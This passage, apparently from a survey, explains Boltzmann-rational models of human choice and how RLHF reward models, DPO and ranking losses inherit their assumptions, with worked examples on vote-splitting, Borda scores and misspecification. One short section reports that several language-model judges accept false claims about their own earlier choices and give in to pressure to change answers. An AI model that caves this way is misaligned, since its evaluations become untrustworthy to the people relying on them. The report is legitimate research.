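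To find this distribution, we maximise −Σ p(x) log p(x) while holding the average reward and the sum of the probabilities fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p(x) = β r(x) + a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. Each shortfall ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.42 gives β = 1 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A person who takes the best option 79 percent of the time and the worst option otherwise gets the same average reward, but her choice probabilities have lower entropy.

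Jeon and colleagues connect this to the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. The match is loose, because Simon's satisficer rejects options below her threshold, whereas the Boltzmann chooser meets the threshold only on average and sometimes takes the worst option. The argument is also about what an observer should assume when she knows only the average, and is not evidence that people's errors have this form.

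### Corrections, instructions and the off switch

The same paper extends the formula to almost anything a person does in response to a robot. The researcher has to specify the options the person could choose from and the robot behaviour each option stands for. In the model, the person chooses among the options according to the rewards of those behaviours.

| Feedback | Menu | What the choice stands for |
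|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory she picks |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectory she shows |
| Correction | Every push she could give the robot's arm | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any trajectory that fits the words |

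The menu of options matters most for instructions. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that could have said so, and the model takes that unused option into account. The model can also combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, the robot learned most from demonstrations at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

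For most kinds of feedback, the researcher has to guess the menu. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the guess is wrong. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, some errors about the menu did no harm on average, because harmful and helpful cases cancelled out, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

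### Nine routes on the right

Debreu's problem with near-copies arises even when the menu is correct. Suppose one route passes to the left of an obstacle and nine almost identical routes pass to the right, all equally good. The Boltzmann model applied to whole routes gives each a probability of 1/10, so it predicts that the person will go right 90 percent of the time. The maximum-entropy argument doesn't help, because entropy also depends on how many options the researcher lists.

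The error carries over to the inferred reward. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the person is indifferent between the sides or likes the left enough to multiply that route's strength by nine. If she really sees two options, left and right, she goes left with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so seeing her go left should multiply the odds that she likes the left by 1.8. The robot's model counts one route on the left and nine on the right, which gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so the robot multiplies those odds by 5. If she goes right, the odds that she is indifferent should be multiplied by 5, but the robot multiplies them by only 1.8. The robot therefore infers too much when she takes the side with fewer routes and too little when she takes the other side.

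Bobu and colleagues' remedy, LESS, divides each trajectory's strength by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ,ξ′), with the sum over all trajectories ξ′.

Here R(ξ) is the reward of trajectory ξ, and s(ξ,ξ′) is its similarity to ξ′. Similarity is highest when two trajectories have the same features, such as length or distance from the obstacle, and falls off along a bell curve as the features diverge. If the nine right-hand routes are exact copies, the model divides the strength of each by nine, and the person goes left half the time. If their similarity to one another is half the maximum, the model divides each strength by 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, and the probability of going left is 1/(1 + 9/5) = 0.36. The model can therefore handle near-copies without the modeler having to decide when to merge them.

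Bobu and colleagues tested the idea online. One group chose between a left and a right route around an obstacle, and 47.5 percent went left. A second group of 37 people saw two extra routes on the right, and 41 percent went left. For the second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23 percent and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. The result counts against the Boltzmann model, but the sample is small. A 95 percent confidence interval around 41 percent runs from about 25 to 56 percent, which is consistent with a partial effect of the extra routes.

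The Boltzmann model sometimes does better than LESS. When Bobu and colleagues simulated people who were Boltzmann-rational, Boltzmann inference recovered their rewards more accurately. They also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug. LESS usually gave steadier results when the robot learned from one demonstration at a time and compared it with only a small sample of alternative trajectories, but the Boltzmann model was steadier when all 12 demonstrations were pooled. LESS also needs a list of features, and two routes that look alike on that list may differ in some way the person cares about.

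### What a wrong model costs

People also depart from the model in ways unrelated to similarity between options. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several known biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. A learner that assumed these people were Boltzmann-rational did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

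The learner often did much better if it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it had the degree wrong. Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than perfectly rational behaviour. If a perfectly rational customer always orders coffee, the learner can infer only that she prefers it. If a customer is Boltzmann-rational and β is known, the learner can also infer how strongly she prefers coffee from how often she orders it. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way under all four, which revealed almost nothing about her reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to her, and her behaviour supplied about half the missing information. These benefits depend on the learner knowing the bias.

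Skalse and Abate used theorems instead of simulations to study what a learner can guarantee with unlimited data. Their 2023 results favour the Boltzmann model over perfect optimality, which is not robust to any error. If a person sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often, a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice still finds a reward with the right optimal behaviour. If the learner must also correctly rank all suboptimal ways of behaving, the guarantee holds only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though the learner may have the wrong β.

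Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured the size of the errors. They proved that two very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, with β = 1, a customer who values coffee at 0.01 and tea at 0 orders coffee 50.25 percent of the time. If the values are reversed, she orders it 49.75 percent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequencies is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. In this example, she loses little if the robot brings the wrong drink, because she is nearly indifferent between the two.

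Errors about how people value the future are more worrying. IRL usually assumes a discount rate, a factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. A learner that assumes 0.95 cannot detect an extra reward of 950 for entering a room followed by a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later, because 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 and the two cancel. If the true rate is 0.96, each visit is worth 950 − 960 = −10 to the person, and larger bonuses and penalties would make the discrepancy arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The same holds for errors about how actions change the world. But the theorems allow for very strange rewards, and Skalse and Abate point out that ruling some of these out in advance might avoid the problem.

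Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too find a bad case. When actions vary continuously, someone who knows the data can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model but whose inferred reward is far from the truth. The construction changes her behaviour only at the actions that happen to be in the data, and they consider this unlikely in practice. Their main theorem says that, on average over data sets,

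squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between true and assumed behaviour.

The gap is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations the person meets. The bound requires that a unique reward fits the data best and that the log-probability of each action curves downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again.

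In their simulations with short-sighted and overconfident people, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, and the inferred reward improved as the assumed model came closer to the players' real behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice, and that nobody has shown how often the curvature condition holds. The spacecraft test also left only one number unknown, the position of the landing pad, so the strange rewards in their theorems could not arise. The evidence from both sides suggests that IRL is fairly safe when the researcher knows the form of the reward and needs to estimate a few numbers, and much less safe when the form is unknown.

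### People who are still learning

All these results assume that the person behaves in a fixed way. But someone new to a film service may watch romances and science fiction for weeks before she finds out that she prefers thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from her choices in the meantime.

One of their models assumes only that she improves, so that her average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values each option, because a person who settles on thrillers may give almost no information about how romances compare with science fiction. In the other model, she makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates of her own rewards that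 approach the true values over time. An observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can recover the individual rewards from the frequencies of her past choices, with an average error that shrinks to zero. This stronger result requires assuming that she keeps making mistakes of a known form.

### Richer models or a simple one

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that Boltzmann rationality is useful but argue that random noise cannot represent the systematic ways people depart from rationality. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge small probabilities and respond to how a question is worded. Many everyday problems are also too hard for anyone to solve optimally. Adding known biases one by one leaves out biases psychologists have not yet discovered, and learning the biases from behaviour faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They recommend models of "resource rationality",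 in which people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Such models narrow down the mistakes a learner should expect, because they explain mistakes by these limits. They also doubt that a single reward number can represent everything people value.

The case for the simple model is partly that it is practical. It has one parameter, applies to many kinds of feedback and tolerates more kinds of error than a model that assumes perfect optimality. A richer model can explain the same choice in more ways, so it needs more data or stronger assumptions to tell a bias from a preference. If a shopper buys the expensive peanuts, a model that allows for inattention can explain the purchase without assuming that she likes the packaging, but the purchase alone doesn't rule out that she does. The robot could test this by pointing to the cheaper pack and seeing whether she changes her mind.

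## Reward models and ranking losses in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system using people's comparisons of its outputs, so people can teach it tasks they can't perform themselves. Few people can steer a jointed robot through a backflip, for example, but most can tell which of two attempts looks better. A network called a reward model learns scores that explain people's choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs with high scores. The standard reward model assumes that raters are Boltzmann-rational when they choose between two outputs.

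### From a rater's choice to a change in scores

Suppose a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The usual reward model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. Let r_w be the score of the answer the rater picked and r_l the score of the other. The Bradley–Terry model gives this choice the probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ is the logistic function, and training reduces

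loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the winner's score r_w is −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)), and the derivative with respect to the loser's score r_l is the same with a plus sign. Each training step therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down equally strongly. The size of each derivative is the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the winner is 2 points ahead, and 0.88 when the winner is 2 points behind. If 70 percent of raters prefer A to B, the average derivative is zero when the model also predicts 70 percent, which corresponds to a score gap of log(7/3) = 0.85.

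Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if a rater follows the Luce rule, the average loss is lowest when exp(r) is proportional to the rater's strengths. A reward model can therefore recover the strengths of such a rater from enough comparisons.

### Clips of robots and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to train networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. If they called the clips equal, each clip got half a vote. The researchers dropped pairs that raters said they could not compare. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards predicted for its steps. The paper cites Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard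 for the formula, which it describes as their choice rule applied to clips. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, because people make slips even when one clip is obviously better. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. If a rater picks a clip that scores 5 points below the other, the loss gradient on each score has magnitude 0.99 with the plain loss but only 0.11 with this allowance, so a single slip has little effect on the scores. The allowance also makes the model slightly violate Luce's axiom. With the café's strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the odds of coffee over milk become 4.6, whereas the product rule requires 4.9.

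Summing the rewards within a clip ignores where the clip ends. Suppose a walker loses one point per step until she reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows her taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips sum to −2, so the model predicts that raters will split evenly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters compare regret instead. When actions have predictable results,

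regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the total reward the walker can still collect if she acts optimally from that point. The first clip has regret −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Knox and colleagues keep the Luce rule but put the negative of regret where the summed reward was, so the odds for the first clip are e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

Knox et al. (2022) collected people's preferences in a simple grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. The rewards learned with the regret model also led to behaviour that matched people's interests better. They proved that, with unlimited data, choices based on regret identify a reward whose optimal behaviour is correct, while choices based on summed reward may not. For example, suppose a walker loses 1 point per step on the way to a goal. Adding 2 points to every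 step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher summed reward, but the walker now gains a point per step and has no reason to hurry to the goal.

The regret model requires raters to recognise good moves, which is harder in tasks they do not know well. The two models give the same predictions when both clips start from the same point and run to the end. Two complete answers to one prompt meet this condition, so the choice of model usually makes no difference for chatbots.

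### Rankings as pairs and as wholes

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. To collect comparisons faster than two answers at a time, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. They split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, and averaged the pairwise losses. When they shuffled the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this overfitting.

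The Plackett–Luce model scores the ranking as a whole instead. For the ranking coffee, tea, milk, the two losses are

pairs: −log(6/9) − log(6/7) − log(3/4) = 0.405 + 0.154 + 0.288 = 0.847

whole ranking: −log(6/10) − log(3/4) = 0.511 + 0.288 = 0.799.

The pairwise sum treats the three results as separate judgements. But in a single ranking, knowing that coffee came above tea raises the probability that it also came above milk from 0.857 to 0.9. The whole ranking therefore has probability 2/3 × 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.45, whereas the pairwise calculation gives 2/3 × 0.857 × 3/4 = 0.43. If people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, both losses lead to the same strengths given enough data, because each pair within such a ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model.

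### Training without a separate reward model

After fitting the reward model, a lab usually trains the language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref for the starting model, and λ for the weight of the penalty. (Most papers call this weight β, but it is not the rationality parameter.) The aim is to maximise the average of

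r(x,y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The best possible model is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer. To see this, substitute π\* into the aim, which becomes λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π\*. The solution is itself a Luce rule, with strength π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) for each answer.

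Nobody can add up Z(x) over all possible answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that avoids the sum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = λ log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so λ log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels in the difference r_w − r_l. Putting what remains into the pairwise loss gives

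loss = −log σ(λ log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − λ log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

DPO lets the lab train the language model directly on the comparisons. The unknown term in the reward multiplies every answer's strength by the same factor, which doesn't change the probabilities under the Luce rule, so the term cancels. Each stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking is also a Luce choice, so the term cancels there too and DPO works for rankings.

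DPO can overfit. With λ = 0.1, to predict odds of 2 to 1, the model must make the winner 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times more probable relative to the loser than it was in the starting model. If every rater picks the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Identity preference optimisation, a later method, uses a squared loss with a fixed target gap, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

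Their survey classifies seven leading methods by their model of preference and lists four under Bradley–Terry, including DPO and standard RLHF. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, also write that most existing methods use pairwise Bradley–Terry data, even though many modern data sets contain longer lists. Their own method uses the Plackett–Luce form of DPO and allows for errors in the ranking. It adds the ordinary loss, with weight 1 − ρ, to the loss for the worst possible ranking, with weight ρ. The worst ranking sorts the answers from lowest score to highest, so the method needn't check every order. In the café example, the worst ranking is milk, tea, coffee, with a loss of 3.40, and setting ρ = 0.1 raises the total loss from 0.80 to 1.06. The extra term discourages large gaps between scores. In their experiments, this made training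 more robust to corrupted rankings and largely preserved performance on clean ones.

### Many raters, one score

All these losses fit one set of scores to choices from many people. Suppose half the raters have odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, and the other half are indifferent among all three. The pooled data show 70 percent for A over B, since (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, and 70 percent for B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply odds of (7/3)² = 5.4 to 1 for A over C, or 84 percent. The true figure is 74 percent, because the first group's odds of 81 to 1 amount to 99 percent, up only from 90 for the other pairs, and the second group stays at 50. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts about 66 percent for A over B and for B over C, and 79 percent for A over C. All three predictions are wrong even though each rater obeys the Luce rule.

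In this example the scores still put the answers in the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that, in general, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average share of votes across all its pairwise contests. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) cite this result in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. When the gradient for an answer's score is zero, its predicted wins against all the others add up to its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score. This argument assumes that raters compare every pair equally often.

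A Borda winner can lose a direct vote. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank A over B over C, and 40 percent rank B over C over A:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. If raters never see C, A gets the highest reward. A fitted Bradley–Terry model always satisfies IIA, but the scores it learns for A and B can depend on whether C was in the training data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports such a reversal in a simulation. Adding a third option moved almost all of the trained model's probability from the majority's choice to the other original option.

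Sometimes no scores can fit the raters' preferences. If three equal groups rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Score differences around this loop must add up to zero, but the log-odds they would have to match add up to 3 log 2. Dong and colleagues prove that reward models with more detailed internal representations can make this problem worse. A crude representation may treat A and C as the same answer, which hides the cycle. A richer one distinguishes them, so the model has to fit preferences that no scores can reproduce. In their tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best.

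A natural remedy is to learn a separate set of scores for each group of raters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, point out that short rankings may not contain enough information to determine these scores. Suppose half the raters rank A, B, C, D and half rank B, A, D, C. Rankings of any three of these answers would have the same frequencies if the two groups instead ranked A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Only rankings of all four can distinguish the two cases. In general, rankings of m answers cannot guarantee a unique solution for k groups when m is 2k − 1 or less, so pairs are too short even for two groups.

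Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings by having a language model write extra answers and placing them at the bottom. On two data sets, this improved the sorting of rankings into groups by an average of 44 percent over simpler models. The placement is a guess, though a ranking model's output matched it for over 81 percent of the extra answers. Knowing which judgements came from the same rater would also help, because it would link short comparisons.

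### When similar answers split the vote

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that the axiom gives language models perverse incentives. Their first example is a version of Debreu's objection. People choose among "dog", "cat" and "feline" to name their favourite pet. Under the Luce rule, adding "feline" as a second word for cat reduces the share of people predicted to choose "dog".

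Training on choices from menus of more than two answers can teach a language model to produce what most people like less. Suppose 60 percent of people like one kind of answer and 40 percent like another, and a menu holds two answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The popular answers get 30 percent of the choices each, and the unpopular one gets 40. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the unpopular answer higher by log(4/3) = 0.29, and the language model learns to write answers of that kind. The problem gets worse when the language model already writes mostly popular answers, because people who like them then split their choices more often. On menus of three, if a share ζ of the model's answers are of the popular kind, Xu and colleagues' theorem implies that the unpopular kind wins whenever fewer than (1 + ζ)/3 of people prefer the popular kind. For ζ = 0.9, the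 unpopular kind wins even if 63 percent of people prefer the popular kind.

The researchers tested the effect on the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", using short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, and it preferred an informative answer about 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test cases. One trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers picked it in fewer than half. The result reverses because three similar answers that split 70 percent of the votes get about 23 percent each, while the lone short answer gets 30 percent.

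Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is mild in the usual procedure, which fits a reward model to pairs and then maximises reward. Two less common methods fail even with pairs, because they use the language model's probability of writing an answer as that answer's score. If 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer, training should make each answer of that kind 1.5 times as probable as each answer of the other kind. But if there are 10 ways to word the popular answer and 100 ways to word the unpopular one, the model writes the popular kind only 13 percent of the time (15/115). Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, which can be worded in more ways.

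Full rankings avoid the reversal in the example with two popular answers. If people rank all three answers and choose at random between those they like equally, the Plackett–Luce loss gives each popular answer odds of 2 to 1 over the unpopular one. Splitting the rankings into pairs gives the true odds of 1.5 to 1. The reversal comes from recording only the favourite, and its size depends on how alike the answers are. Bakshi and colleagues found a much smaller effect in tests with answers from related language models on many prompts.

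### Raters who miss a swapped answer

The quality of a reward model is limited by the choices it learns from. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested 50 people for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. The participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, 200 times in all, the page asking for the explanation presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice. Participants failed to detect 91 percent of these swaps (95 percent interval 86 to 94), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected.

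Wu also told fifteen language-model judges that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. When the judges had given only a label, with no reasons to look back on, acceptance rose in four of them, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. The median judge gave in 91 percent of the time when openly pressured to change its answer. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

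The human experiment suggests that many preferences are weak and that raters' explanations are poor evidence for them. It does not show that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after the choice, and a rater who found the two answers almost equally good might easily miss it.

Wu reversed some labels at random before training reward models to see how bad labels would affect them. Reversing 10 percent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers fell by half when Wu reversed 16 percent of labels for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one. The Bradley–Terry loss should produce this pattern. If 80 percent of raters prefer A and one label in ten is reversed, 74 percent of the labels favor A, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. Errors on close calls did far more harm, and the judges accepted false choices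 most readily when their preferences were weak.

Real inconsistency may not be random either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the least consistent raters from a data set about harmful content. This changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Their results are more relevant to RLHF than choice blindness is, because the labels changed.

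### Keeping only the order, or dropping the score

In 2024, Sun and colleagues answered worries about the Bradley–Terry model by arguing that a reward model's probabilities can be wrong as long as better answers score higher. This is a good defence when a system writes several answers and shows the one with the highest score. It is weaker for training with a penalty, where the best model depends on exp(r/λ) and so on the size of the gaps between scores. With λ = 1 and two answers equally likely at the start, a gap of 1 makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 3 makes it 20 times as likely. Changing λ can correct gaps that are all too large by the same factor, but not gaps that are wrong by different factors. The order can also be wrong, as in the Borda example.

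Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with the probability that people prefer one answer to another. It treats training as a game between two language models, each trained to write the answer people prefer. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, explain that the equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time on average against any other model. In the Borda example it always gives A, with or without C, and in the three-way cycle it gives each answer a third of the time. *Jackpot!* found the same stability in its simulation and concluded that the method satisfies IIA. That holds when one answer beats all the others, but it fails in the cycle, where removing C takes the model from giving A and B equally often to always giving A.

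Nash learning also serves minorities poorly. When most people prefer one answer, the model may give that answer every time, even when asked for several. Cai and Zheng prove that drawing k answers from such a model cannot guarantee a win rate noticeably above one half, even if each user picks a favourite from the k. They show that a model trained to keep its answers varied can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1), which is 75 percent for three answers.
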